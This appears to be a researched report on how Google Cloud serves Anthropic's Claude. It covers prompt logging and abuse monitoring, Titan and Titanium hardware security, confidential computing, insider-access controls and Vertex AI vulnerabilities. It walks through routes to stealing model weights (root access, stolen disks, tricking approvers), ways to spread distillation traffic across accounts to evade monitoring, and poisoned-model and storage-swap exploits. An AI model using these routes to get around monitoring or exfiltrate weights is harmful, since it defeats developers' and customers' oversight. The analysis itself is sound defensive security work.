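| Opus 4.7 or later and Sonnet 5 or later, within the Cyber Verification Program | Up to 30 days | Google states no sharing requirement, but Anthropic's automated tools may analyse the logs |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Up to 30 days | Google says the customer must enable sharing; Anthropic says the data stays with Google |
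| Fable 5.1 and 5.2, Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Up to 30 days | Google states no sharing requirement, and Anthropic says the data stays with Google, but its automated tools may analyse the logs |

Prompts sent to Fable 5.2 are logged, but it is unclear whether they are shared with the model's developer. The addendum allows review by "authorized personnel" without saying whose employees they are, and it never mentions sending prompts to the developer. A hospital that must be able to say exactly who has seen its patients' notes would need a written answer from Google.

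### Why customers objected and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule on June 9, 2026, with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It argued that some attacks cannot be detected from a single request. Someone may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A large espionage or extortion campaign can be split into many small tasks that each look harmless. The operator cannot compare these prompts if it deletes each one as soon as Claude answers.

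Many companies had zero data retention agreements, under which nobody kept their prompts. The new rule overrode those agreements on every platform, as Forrester warned its clients. Securosis complained that customers had gone to a cloud company partly because it was a neutral party between them and the model's developer, and that it no longer was.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customers' more practical complaints. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and rewrite contracts. Rules restrict who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, so a reviewer from Anthropic would be a problem even if the review itself were reasonable. These companies generally accepted that monitoring was useful but wanted to hold the data and do the reviewing themselves.

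Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on September 1, 2026. The customer can store the prompts and responses in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberweapons or the use of stolen logins. When they find something, they create a report called a Safety Case, which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or feed into its existing monitoring software. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the report contains no prompts or responses, and no staff of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but the customer pays for the storage.

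Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, wrote that customers can now keep the data on their own servers. For a Google Cloud customer, that would normally mean Google Cloud Storage, which is on Google's disks. The prompts would stay in Google's buildings, but the hospital would get back the control that the addendum takes away, both over the key and over who may read the data.

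Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026) announced that the new system entered public beta on November 23, 2026, after trials with companies including Stripe and Salesforce. Pogorelec lists Claude on Google Cloud among the platforms that offer it. In the Google-managed service, Google runs the safeguards and the data stays in Google's environment. This should end the confusion about data sharing for customers who use it.

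It is less clear how much of the system a Google customer can switch on today. Only eligible organisations can join. Pogorelec also calls the system available at AWS, but AWS's documentation still describes customer-owned storage and keys as planned. In the meantime, AWS gives eligible customers plain zero data retention until December 31, 2026. Google's abuse-monitoring page did not mention Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in late November. According to the page, some developers offer zero data retention for specific models, and a project with the developer's approval is exempt from the addendum. As a stopgap, Anthropic has offered eligible customers this kind of exemption when they use Fable for internal business applications. A hospital that applied now might therefore get the stopgap first and the full system later.

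### What these controls do for the weights

These controls all act on requests to Claude. A thief who copies the stored weights sends no request, so they need no role in the hospital's project and leave no prompt in the log for a classifier to flag.

For example, the limits on who may call Mythos keep most people from asking the less restricted version of Fable 5's underlying model for help with a cyberattack. But they probably don't reduce the number of places where a thief could find the weights, because Google serves Fable 5 to customers in general. If Fable's safeguards are separate programs around the model, as the rerouting of questions to Opus 4.8 suggests, then a copy taken from a Fable server would be as capable as Mythos and have none of those safeguards.

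Logging is more useful against distillation. Someone distilling Claude needs a great many of its answers and can spread the requests over many accounts. A million questions over 30 days from a hundred accounts come to about 333 per account per day, which could look like normal use by a busy office. Someone comparing a month of prompts across all hundred accounts might notice that the questions follow the same pattern. The addendum would allow Google to look for this, because its purpose includes enforcing restrictions on how customers use a model. But neither company lists distillation among the things it monitors for.

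Enterprise Frontier Safeguards may be weaker here than the rule it replaces. Its warnings go to the customer's security team, which is appropriate if an outsider is using the customer's stolen login, but not if the customer is training the imitation, because the warnings then go to the party responsible. Anthropic could still find out in other ways, such as from an unusual volume of requests if Google shares those figures.

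An imitator could also avoid the strict rules by choosing a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 is not Advanced AI in ordinary use, so Google doesn't log its prompts by default. Anthropic recommends that customers of the Google-managed service keep at least 30 days of logs themselves, but an imitator has no reason to do that. Google bills for tokens, so it would know how many each project had used, but it would have no stored prompts to examine.

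## What the Titan chip and the Titanium architecture protect

Google relies partly on its hardware to stop someone from taking Claude's weights directly from the machines that hold them. The hardware checks the software a server starts with, gives the server an identity that other machines can verify, and encrypts what the server stores and sends. These protections work well against a thief who tampers with a server or steals a disk, but much less well against an administrator with full rights on a running server, because by then the weights are in memory and ready for use.

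### From power-on to the operating system

When a server powers on, its processor first runs firmware, a small program stored in a flash memory chip on the motherboard. The firmware sets up the hardware and starts a boot loader, which loads the operating system. Malicious firmware is hard to find because it runs before any security software, and reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove it. It could let an intruder read the weights each time Google loads them.

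Google's defence is Titan, a security chip of its own design. Titan sits between the flash chip and the first component that reads it, so every byte of the boot firmware passes through Titan (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017, *Titan in depth*). It is a very small computer. A Google speaker at a 2018 chip conference put its power use at 15 milliwatts (Cutress, 2018, *Hot Chips 2018*).

Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) describes what happens when a server with a Titan chip powers on:

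1. Titan holds the main processor in reset, so that it can't run anything, and starts its own boot code. This code is in read-only memory, and nobody can change it after manufacture.
2. Titan tests all of its own memory for tampering.
3. The boot code checks the digital signature on Titan's firmware and loads the firmware if the signature is valid.
4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware. Until that check succeeds, the processor can't read the flash chip.
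5. Titan releases the processor, which runs the firmware that Titan has just checked.
6. The boot firmware loads further programs, and the processor can send Titan a record of each one.

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given file. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if a single bit of the file changes. Google keeps the private key that signs Titan's firmware in an offline device, and several people have to approve the key's use.

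Google calls the result first-instruction integrity, meaning that Google can identify a machine's boot firmware and operating system from the first instruction the processor ran. With Titan, the check happens before anything runs on the main processor. A later check would be less reliable, because a malicious program that ran first could show the checker a clean copy of the firmware and hide the altered one.

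### How a server gets its credentials

A valid signature proves that Google once approved the firmware, but not that Google still wants to use it, because Google also signed older versions that are now known to have flaws. Google's machines therefore also measure their software. Before each layer hands over control, it computes a hash of the next one, a short fingerprint that changes if the program changes. Titan measures the boot firmware, the boot firmware measures the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel measures the programs above it.

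According to Google Cloud's (2024) paper on boot integrity, machines in Google's data centres prove their identity to each other before they exchange traffic. Each machine does this with its own private key and a certificate from an authority inside Google. The key is encrypted on disk, and Titan decrypts it only if these measurements show that the machine has booted the right software.

Google renews this arrangement whenever it updates a machine. Its automation system specifies to the credential system which versions the machine should run. The credential system requests from Titan an encryption key that works only with those versions, and checks that the conditions on the key match the request. It then issues a new credential, encrypts it with that key and stores it on the machine's disk.

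A machine that starts the wrong kernel can't decrypt its credential. Other machines reject its connections, and Google's scheduler gives it no work until it has been automatically repaired. Google describes this as implicit attestation. A machine's ability to use its credential serves as evidence of what it is running, in place of the signed evidence it would send in ordinary attestation. For a server that will run Claude, the credential presumably matters most when the server requests the weights, because a machine that can't prove its identity shouldn't receive them.

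### Repairing a flaw

Suppose researchers find a security flaw in kernel version A. Google distributes version B, issues new credentials that only a machine running B can decrypt, and revokes the old ones. If an intruder keeps a server on version A to keep exploiting the flaw, that server can no longer join its cluster or receive jobs. Google handles flaws in the boot firmware the same way.

Titan's own firmware is a harder case, since the flawed component is then the one doing the checking. Google's answer is to build the version number into Titan's keys. Firmware with version number n can obtain the keys for version n and for every earlier version, but not for a later one. Google Cloud describes this property without giving a formula. A chain of one-way functions would produce it. If H is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse, the hardware can set

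K₇ = H(K₈), K₆ = H(K₇), and so on.

Firmware that receives K₇ can work out K₆ but has no way to get K₈.

If version 7 turns out to have a serious flaw, Google releases version 8 and encrypts each machine's new credential with a key that depends on K₈. A chip that still runs version 7 can't decrypt the credential, even if an attacker has complete control of its firmware. Version 8 can still decrypt everything that older versions encrypted. Savagaonkar and Porter call this ability to restore trust after a flaw "remediation" and count it among Titan's main advantages over ordinary secure boot. However, the boot code in Titan's read-only memory can't be patched, so a serious flaw there would probably mean replacing chips.

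### How each Titan chip gets its identity

All of these checks work only if Google can tell a genuine Titan chip from an imitation. Each chip gets its identity at a contractor's plant, in a secure room with four cameras and no people. A machine connects the new chip to another Titan chip, which Google calls a Scribe. The new chip generates a random secret, burns it permanently into its fuses and derives a pair of keys from it. The Scribe reads the public key, signs a record of it and sends the record to a Google database.

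The secret never leaves the new chip, so neither the Scribe nor the contractor has a copy. When Google installs the chip in a data centre, its systems compare the chip's public key with those in the database. An impostor that copied the public key still couldn't produce the signatures that go with it.

A thief could use a stolen Scribe to endorse fake chips if it could still sign. Google therefore covers the Scribe in epoxy with tamper-evident markings and keeps its signing key only in memory that is erased when the device loses power. To get the key back, the Scribe has to fetch an encrypted copy from a Google service. According to Cutress, each chip also records the stages of its life by blowing more fuses, which can't be undone. Production and development are mutually exclusive stages, so an attacker can't turn a chip from a working server back into a more open development chip.

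These protections prevent an outsider from connecting their own server to Google's network and requesting a copy of the model's weights.

### The rest of Titanium

Titan is one part of the Titanium architecture. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists the attackers that the architecture addresses: insiders who can touch the hardware, insiders who can log in to systems, and outsiders who have got into some part of the network, often with an employee's stolen account. The physical attacks include stealing a drive, tapping a network cable, and plugging in a malicious device that reads a server's memory.

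Titan is vulnerable to physical attack because it is a separate chip that communicates with the processor over wires on the motherboard. An attacker could attach a device to those wires and alter the traffic. Google's threat model includes this attack, which could expose the machine's decrypted credential. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust to which Google contributes, addresses the problem by moving the checks inside the processor's package, so an attacker would have to tamper with the chip itself. It measures the chip's firmware and signs the measurements with a hardware-protected key.

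Caliptra also reports whether a chip's debugging features are switched on. Engineers need these features to diagnose faults, but Google Cloud says they give the highest possible level of access to data in a server. Google assigns production work only to machines that report the intended settings.

Titanium's offload processors encrypt disks and network traffic in place of the server's main processor, which leaves fewer components that could leak keys. Someone who taps a cable sees only encrypted data. Google makes an exception for some of its machine-learning infrastructure, where it protects traffic with a proprietary method and gives no details. This may matter for large models, since their weights may well travel over that infrastructure's network links when a server loads them.

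Google also designs its own motherboards, which lack many of the connectors an attacker might use. If a machine's firmware is corrupted, Google can rebuild the machine from a single working Titan chip. Its internal credential services increasingly take account of regions, so an intruder who gets into one site needs further credentials to reach another. This would help contain a break-in, but a thief seeking the weights needs to reach only one region that serves Claude.

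### Whether this covers the machines that run large models

Google's documents cover TPU and GPU servers, but they describe types of hardware, not particular services. The Titan page mentions that Google can pair the chip with a machine learning accelerator. The Titanium paper lists GPUs and TPUs among the chips whose firmware Caliptra helps verify. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief about a service for phone users, Google extended Titanium to TPU hardware with the sixth generation, Trillium. The seventh, Ironwood, should therefore have it too.

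The best evidence for GPU servers comes from a system that Google built for Apple. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes Titan as deployed across Google's fleet and lists it among the protections for servers with Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

Claude's servers are therefore probably covered, whichever kind of chip they use. Titan's checks don't depend on whose files a server will hold, so they help protect Anthropic's weights as much as a customer's prompts. The extent of this coverage is less certain, because the paper on boot integrity applies to "production machines that are equipped with Titan", and a statement that Caliptra works for GPUs doesn't mean every GPU in service has it. Google may also run some older, less popular Claude models on chips from before Trillium.

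### Altered firmware

If a repair technician added a hidden program to the boot firmware of a server that will run Claude, intending to copy the weights, Titan would detect a signature mismatch at the next start and keep the processor in reset. The server wouldn't boot, so the program couldn't run and copy the weights.

A technician might install old firmware that Google signed but that has a publicly known vulnerability. The signature is valid, but Google has tied the machine's credential to a newer firmware version, so the server can't decrypt the credential and receives no work, and therefore no weights. Titan can also block firmware that Google has revoked.

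The technician would then need an unknown flaw in the current firmware, or Google's signing key. An outside intruder could instead break into the server's operating system after it boots correctly. Titan checks software at startup and when somebody updates the firmware, but it doesn't watch every program that runs in between. If the intruder can't change the firmware or the kernel, a restart should remove them, and they would have to break in again.

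This is an obstacle for a spy who wants to read a hospital's prompts for a year. It is less of an obstacle for a thief who wants weights, because the thief can copy them in minutes and doesn't need to come back. Asked at the 2018 conference where the next vulnerability would be, Google's speaker called software the weakest link.

### A stolen disk

Titan can't protect a stolen drive, because a thief can connect it to another computer and bypass the server, its firmware and its security chip. Google's data centres have metal detectors to catch people carrying drives out, but Google designed its encryption on the assumption that the detectors may fail.

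A thief who stole a drive full of Claude's weights would have a terabyte of what looks like random numbers, because Google never permanently stores the keys for encrypted data on the machine the drive is attached to. A separate key service holds the keys and releases them to the storage service, and Caliptra lets Google make their release depend on the machine's identity and firmware. The boot checks therefore help indirectly, because a tampered server can't get the keys either. Google also turns on the drives' built-in encryption as a second layer.

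NCC Group, a security company, reviewed one version of this design for Google. *Public Report* (Visinescu, 2024) describes the review, which took ten person-days and covered Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk, a kind of virtual disk. The reviewers aimed to confirm that the key to the data exists in readable form only inside protected hardware, and that nobody can extract it from there. The review is reassuring about Google's competence, but it doesn't show how Google stores Claude's weights, because this disk is an option Google sells to its customers.

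A thief could also try to read the weights from a server's memory with a cold boot attack, which involves freezing the memory modules, pulling them out and reading them elsewhere before the contents fade. Google encrypts memory on machines that use confidential computing and on ordinary machines in edge data centres, which it considers less secure. This suggests that it may not encrypt memory on ordinary machines in its main data centres. However, most of a model's weights are in the accelerators' own memory, which is in the same package as the chip, so a thief can't unplug it like a memory module.

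### An administrator on a correctly booted machine

Suppose an engineer has root access (full administrative rights) to a server that runs Claude. The server has booted the software that Google intended. Titan has decrypted the machine's credential, the key service has released the key to the stored weights, and the loading program has copied the weights onto the chips. Even though all of the protections have worked, the weights are now in memory in readable form.

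An engineer with root access to an ordinary Linux server can read the memory of any program. They could read the weights while the loader has them in memory, or use the loader's credentials to request the file from storage again. Copying the weights from the accelerators' memory takes more effort, but the drivers that copy data onto the chips can generally copy it back. Every signature would still be valid if a colleague restarted the server to check it.

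Encryption at rest doesn't help either, because the storage service decrypts the file for anyone with the right credentials.

Titan can make the engineer easier to catch. Savagaonkar and Porter explain that it can link each log entry to a counter that only goes up, and sign the link. If the engineer deletes entry 4,812, there is a gap between 4,811 and 4,813, and the engineer can't forge the missing signature, even with root access. But this works only if the action produces a log entry and somebody reads the log, and by then the engineer may have moved the copy elsewhere.

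Google does describe barriers against insiders who log in. According to the Titanium paper, the offload processors help keep administrators out of customers' environments, so Google's staff can't get into the layer beneath a customer's virtual machine. But in the Google-managed service, Claude runs on servers that Google operates for itself, and the paper doesn't specify how far this barrier applies there. Software and staff rules, not Titan, determine whether any Google engineer has root access to those servers.

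### How confidential computing would change the third case

Confidential computing is meant to protect a virtual machine's memory from the host it runs on. Processors from AMD and Intel can encrypt that memory with a key that stays inside the processor. Programs in the virtual machine work normally, but the host system and administrators with root access to it can read only encrypted data.

To protect Claude this way, Anthropic might encrypt the weights before handing them over and keep the key. A protected virtual machine on Google's server would send Anthropic an attestation, signed by the processor, that identified the software inside it. If Anthropic had approved that software, it would send the key in a form that only that virtual machine could read. The virtual machine would decrypt the weights and pass them to the accelerators over an encrypted link, and the accelerators would have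 to block the host from reading them back. The engineer would then find encrypted data on the disk and in the server's memory. Anthropic has explored designs of this kind.

Protecting the weights depends on which systems can use the decryption key. A hospital can encrypt a prompt on its own computer before sending it, but the weights start out as a file in Google's storage. If Google's ordinary systems can decrypt that file, an engineer with access to them can copy the weights without going through the protected machine. A confidential service designed for prompts could therefore leave the weights exposed.

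Anthropic would also have to trust the software inside the protected machine, since that software handles the weights in readable form. Researchers have broken several generations of the protective hardware, often with physical access to a machine, and Google has physical access to all of its machines.

### Private AI Compute and its audit

Google already runs some of its own models in roughly this way. Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, handles requests from phones that involve sensitive data and need a larger model than a phone can run. The phone encrypts the request, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's network address. The request then goes through servers in AMD-protected virtual machines to a group of TPUs, where a Gemini model computes the answer.

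For the TPUs, Google built the Titanium Intelligence Enclave, a hardened platform that it describes as comparable to a standard protected environment. The TPU servers run only software that has passed attestation. Nobody can open a command line on them, even in emergencies when engineers could normally override the rules. By default, data can't leave through logs, crash reports or other channels.

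The engineer in the third case would find it very hard to work under these restrictions. The restrictions probably protect Gemini's weights, while they are on such a server, as much as they protect the user's request. However, Google's promise is about user data and doesn't cover how Google guards the stored file from which it loads Gemini. Google also has less reason to worry, since Gemini is its own model.

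Google hired NCC Group to examine the system. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work. They spent 21 days on the overall architecture, including the hardened TPU platform, 64 on selected parts, such as the encrypted connections, the relay and the servers that receive requests, and 15 on the public report. The review did not cover AMD's protected virtual machines. The consultants found several flaws, including a way to identify users, under certain conditions, from the timing of their traffic, but rated the notable ones as low in risk or hard to exploit.

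Anderson and colleagues' main conclusion is that users get a high level of protection from malicious insiders, because no single insider controls enough of the system, but that Google as a whole could still get at the data. Every server relies on a central Google program, Borg Prime, to confirm that the other servers are genuine. Google's management could take the data by having Borg Prime approve a modified server that sent out copies.

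The consultants consider this unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips can always add a hidden way to get data out. In principle, encryption methods that allow computing on data without ever decrypting it could solve the problem, but a modern AI model needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks those methods can handle now. Because Google designs its TPUs, protected hardware could stop a Google engineer from taking weights stored on them, but it couldn't fully stop the company itself.

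### What Google sells to others

Google's customers can also rent machines with confidential computing, although the options for large models are still limited. The table shows the latest published status of each option.

| Product or service | Accelerator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI Compute | TPUs, from Trillium on | In use, for Google's Gemini models |
| Confidential Space | Nvidia H100 | Generally available |
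| Confidential G4 machines | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Preview, announced June 2026 |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Nvidia Blackwell | Announced June 2026 |
| TPU 8tx | TPU 8t | Coming soon |
| Confidential Compute for OpenAI's models | Not specified | Planned |

Lugani and Narjala (2026) write in *Verifiable, private AI* that the G4 machines encrypt data moving between the processor and the GPU. They suggest using the machines for "sensitive models" as well as private prompts. Each RTX PRO 6000 GPU in these machines has 96 GB of memory, so the model with a trillion one-byte weights would need at least eleven of them, or at least thirteen 80 GB H100s. A setup of that size would also have to protect the traffic between the GPUs.

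Confidential Space is for organisations that want to compute on shared data without showing it to each other or to Google. Lugani and Narjala report that customers can now have Intel, instead of Google, check the attestation before anyone releases a key. An outside checker makes it harder for Google to approve a modified machine on its own, as Borg Prime could in Private AI Compute. NCC Group's *Public Report* describes spring 2025 tests, on Google's live systems, of a version of Confidential Space that included Intel's service.

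The arrangement with Apple comes closest to what Anthropic might want. Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI for Apple's devices, and in June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres. The servers combine Titan with the confidential computing features of Intel's processors and Nvidia's GPUs, and Apple and Google published the source code of the host software so that outsiders can inspect it. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla promise "no privileged runtime access", which would keep out an engineer with root access. Google can evidently run another company's AI on hardware that keeps Google's own administrators out. But Apple wanted this to protect its users' data, and it had the bargaining power to get a platform built for that.

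The TPU 8tx, the important product for protection on TPUs, is not yet available. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) announced it on November 9. It connects existing TPU 8t chips to AMD processors and extends the processors' protection to the TPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* quotes Google as promising to keep "model weights protected and isolated even while in active use". Google is referring to weights as well as customers' data, which it seldom does when it describes its security.

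AMD describes the protection more precisely, saying that the weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and in transit, and that hardware isolates them while the TPU is running. This seems to mean that they are readable inside the TPU but inaccessible to the host. Each chip has 216 GB of memory, so five could hold the trillion-weight model. Google claims almost no loss of speed, which would remove a common reason for leaving such protection off.

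Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the 8tx as "coming soon" and describes it as suitable for governments and regulated companies that run "frontier or proprietary models". TechRadar reports that Google has not yet published key details of the security design, and that Google's documentation still rules out attaching TPUs to confidential virtual machines. AMD and Google both call the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with confidential computing enforced by hardware. If they are right, the isolation of the TPUs in Private AI Compute probably relies more on Google's software.

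### Claude and OpenAI's models

Google does not say that it uses confidential computing to serve Claude. Its brief on Private AI Compute covers Gemini, and Lugani and Narjala's survey of Google's confidential products includes Apple's service but neither Claude nor any other partner model. Google Cloud has announced a preview of confidential computing for Vertex AI Workbench, where developers write and test code in notebooks. Workbench is a different part of the platform from the endpoints that handle requests to Claude.

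Google hasn't said that it protects Claude this way, and the most likely explanation is that its managed service doesn't, or at least not everywhere. Hospitals and banks would care about such a feature, and Google has advertised it for Apple and promised it for OpenAI. Google might still protect Claude this way without advertising it, because the rule against combining TPUs with confidential virtual machines applies to customers, and Private AI Compute shows that Google can do more on its own servers. Wherever Claude runs without this protection, an administrator with root access to the server could read the weights, and Anthropic depends on Google to limit that access to very few people.

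Google plans to add Confidential Compute for OpenAI's models. In October 2026, Pogorelec listed it beside an option for zero data retention and gave no date. Both features seem meant to protect customers' data. OpenAI presented the partnership to regulated industries as a way to control who can access sensitive information and how it is used. Confidential Compute that hid prompts from Google's staff would satisfy those customers even if Google kept a readable copy of GPT-6 in storage. To protect OpenAI's weights from a Google administrator, OpenAI or someone else outside Google would have to hold the key to them, and Google hasn't said who would hold it.

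## How Google separates customers and limits its own staff

Three Google papers, last updated in May and June 2024, describe how the company limits its engineers' access to its production systems, which are the machines and programs that serve real users. Most of the rules are the same whatever files a machine holds.

In its paper on protecting production services, Google describes two ways an insider can get into a service. They can use administrative access, by logging in or sending commands, or they can change the service's software so that it carries out the theft.

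### Changing the program that loads the weights

An engineer who added a few lines to the program that loads Claude onto the chips, to send a copy of the weights somewhere else, would never have to log in to the server. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* explains how the company tries to prevent this. Borg is the system that decides which of Google's machines runs which program. The engineer's change would have to pass through four stages:

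1. **Code review.** The engineer submits the change to Google's central store of source code. At least one other engineer has to approve it, and the owners of the program have to agree.
2. **Verified build.** An isolated system, closed to the engineer, turns the source code into a program that can run. It also signs a certificate that lists the sources and a hash of the result. If the engineer alters the finished program, the signature no longer matches.
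3. **Deployment.** Borg starts the program as a job. The job's settings go through the same review as the code, so the engineer can't just change the address to which the program sends its output.
4. **Identity.** The job runs under a service identity, which works like a staff badge for programs. Other systems look at this identity to decide which files the job may read. Only the staff who run a service can start or change jobs under its identity.

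Binary Authorization links these stages by checking each new job against its service's policy, which sets out what code and settings may run under the service's identity. Borg's central controller makes this check before it gives the job the certificate that proves its identity. If the engineer skipped the review and tried to start a private version of the loader, Borg would reject the job, even if the engineer was otherwise allowed to start jobs for the service. The engineer could perhaps start another program under a different identity, but that program shouldn't be able to open the weights file.

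At least once a day, Google also checks jobs that are already running and alerts the owners of any that break their policy. For protecting weights, the check before a job starts matters far more, because a daily check would probably come too late.

Code can bypass that check in several ways. In an emergency, a developer can start unreviewed code by setting a special flag and writing a justification. Google then records a snapshot of the code and notifies its central security team and the team that owns the service. This would identify a thief, though perhaps only after the copy had left. Services without access to sensitive data, and a few others with an approved exception, can have a looser policy or none. For some machine-learning code that developers change constantly, Google replaces human review with other controls, which it doesn't describe. This exception probably covers research rather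 than a finished service such as Claude.

Google also acknowledges that it often doesn't review every change outside developers make to software it imports. If Anthropic supplies its own serving software, Google's reviewers may have examined only part of the program that handles the weights. Anthropic has a strong incentive to review that code itself, which lessens the concern.

### Logging in as an administrator

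Google calls its limits on administrators No Persons, or NoPe, because they aim to remove people from routine work on production systems. The limits apply to production roles, whose members can read, change or delete the data that the role owns and run programs with its authority. A member of the role under which Claude's loader runs could therefore take the weights.

Under the strictest version of NoPe, nobody holds a role permanently. An engineer who needs one has to request it, give a business reason and get another authorised person's approval. Google then grants the role for a limited time, typically less than a day. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason has to refer to an ongoing emergency, so a thief would have to wait for an outage or cause one.

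Engineers do most of their work without joining the role, through tools that Google calls safe proxies. A safe proxy runs commands for the engineer, but only those on a fixed list. Google can let it run harmless commands immediately, such as one that shows how much memory a program is using. Commands that delete or access data need a second person's approval. Reading a file of weights would presumably need that approval too.

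A shell, a command line on the machine itself, is the most powerful kind of access because it lets someone run almost anything. Google has taken shell access to production machines away from most of its staff. Where a team can't predict which commands it will need, another person approves each one before it runs. A few teams that work on the lowest layers of the infrastructure still have shells, also with approval. An engineer can open a shell without anyone else's approval only when a failure has locked Google out of its own systems. Google keeps the keys for this on offline, tamper-resistant hardware and records the whole session.

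These records are harder to destroy than ordinary logs because both the machine and a central server record each attempt to open a shell. Deleting the machine's log leaves the server's copy. Google also uses software to check the commands for malicious behaviour, but it concedes that such detection is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation".

Google's promise covers only people acting alone. Two engineers working together could approve each other's requests, and an intruder who had stolen both their accounts could do the same. A single engineer could also deceive a colleague into approving a request. For example, a request to inspect the memory of a crashed Claude server sounds like ordinary maintenance, and the approver may be busy and unable to see what the engineer will copy. The rules also don't constrain Google's management, which can change them.

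### Which rules apply to every service

The table shows how far Google says each control extends. "Foundational" services are those that all of Google's products depend on, such as the systems that check identities.

| Control | Where it applies | Exceptions that Google names |
|---|---|---|
| Review of code by a second engineer | Most of Google's source code | Many outside developers' changes, some machine-learning code |
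| A Binary Authorization policy | Every service on Borg | The policy can be loose or switch the check off; emergencies |
| Second person's approval for administrative access | All foundational services, and others that have adopted it | Lockouts |
| No shell on production machines | Most staff | A few low-level teams, with approval; lockouts |
| Security team reviews every access it granted | Foundational services | None |
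| Separate machines | Foundational services | None |

Claude isn't a foundational service, because Gmail and Google's login system would keep working if it stopped. Google says that many other services use the strictest settings, including Cloud SQL, Filestore, Spanner and Borg itself, but it doesn't name Vertex AI. It also says that individual services may need more time to adopt the latest controls, and Vertex AI could well be one of them because it has grown so quickly. But the list is more than two years old and gives only examples, so Vertex AI's absence from it is weak evidence that the platform lacks the strictest settings.

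Google sorts programs into four classes (foundational, sensitive, hardened and unhardened) to decide which may share a machine. Sensitive programs can cause widespread outages or have access to data such as customers' files. Hardened programs matter less but have passed Binary Authorization or run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can access. All other non-foundational programs are unhardened and have to run on development machines. Claude's servers handle customers' prompts, so they should count as sensitive and share machines only with sensitive or hardened programs.

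A program that only copies the weights from one region to another is harder to classify, because it never handles prompts. Google's policies require Binary Authorization for identities with access to user data "and any other sensitive information". Weights are sensitive information by any reasonable reading, and Google's engineers would probably treat them that way, but the papers' examples are mostly about users' data.

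Claude may not run directly on Borg, either. Outside researchers' tests show that the platform runs customers' own models on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs). Google has extended Binary Authorization to systems other than Borg, and says the details vary by system.

### Tenant projects

Google normally spreads its customers' data across shared machines, so a hospital and a bank can use the same hardware. Google separates customers mainly through identities, permissions and isolation between programs. On Vertex AI, the tenant project is an important part of this separation.

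A tenant project is a Google Cloud project that Google owns and uses to run a service for a customer. The best public description of Vertex AI's tenant projects comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its *Pickle in the Middle* explains that they contain the clusters, containers and accounts the service needs. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* found that training and deploying a customer's model can involve three tenant projects: one for tuning, one for the customer's own training code and one for the finished model.

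If the hospital uploads a model that reads X-rays, Google runs it in a tenant project set up for the hospital, separate from the one that runs the bank's fraud model. An account that can read files in the hospital's tenant project should have no rights in the bank's, so a malicious program hidden in the X-ray model should not be able to reach anything that belongs to the bank.

But Google also has to move things between the tenant project and the hospital's own project. It does this with service agents, which are accounts that Google creates and controls, with permissions in the customer's project. The customer rarely looks at them. If a malicious program takes over one of these accounts, the damage depends on how many permissions Google gave it by default. In most of Unit 42's findings, the underlying problem was that Google had given too many.

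Google-managed Claude probably runs outside any one customer's tenant project, because all its customers use the same weights and can send only requests, not programs of their own. A self-deployed partner model is more likely to run in a tenant project, since it serves a single customer.

### What Unit 42 found in 2024

Unit 42 published *ModeLeak* in November 2024, after testing Vertex AI in a project of its own. It reported two flaws.

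The researchers started with the permissions of a user who could run custom training jobs and do little else. These jobs run the user's own code, and Google ran them under a service agent, an account with far wider rights than the user had. Through that account, the researchers could read all the project's stored files and database tables. They also downloaded some of Google's internal container images, but couldn't tell how serious this was.

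For the second test, they deployed a model altered to run their code, to simulate a customer unknowingly deploying a poisoned model downloaded from a public website. The code ran in the tenant project under a read-only account. That was enough access to copy every model that anyone had deployed from the test project, including models that other teams at the company had made.

The copies also included adapters for tuned language models. An adapter is a relatively small set of extra weights that a customer gets by training an existing model on its own data. This training doesn't change the large underlying model, and Unit 42 did not report copying any of the underlying models. Google's console didn't allow users to export tuned language models, but the researchers got the adapters from the storage behind the service.

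Google's ban on exporting the weights of self-deployed partner models resembles a greyed-out button. Such a restriction protects the weights only as well as the permissions on the underlying storage do. Nobody has reported testing whether a self-deployed model had the same weakness, and Google may store those weights quite differently. A partner would have an obvious reason to ask about this before agreeing to self-deployment.

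Google had fixed both flaws by the time Unit 42 published. SC Media reported the researchers' advice that customers restrict who can deploy models in sensitive projects and keep test environments separate from live ones.

### The software kit flaw of 2026

The flaw that Unit 42 reported in 2026 was more serious in one respect, because the attacker could be a stranger. It was in Google's Python software kit, ready-made code that developers use to upload and manage models on Vertex AI.

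The kit puts a model in temporary storage before Vertex AI collects it. If the developer didn't choose a location, the kit picked one with a predictable name and didn't check who owned it. An attacker in another organisation could therefore receive the victim's model and swap it for a malicious one. The attacker needed a Google Cloud project and the victim's project ID, which is often public. The attack worked only if the victim hadn't used the default storage in that region before, and the attacker had to make the swap within about two and a half seconds.

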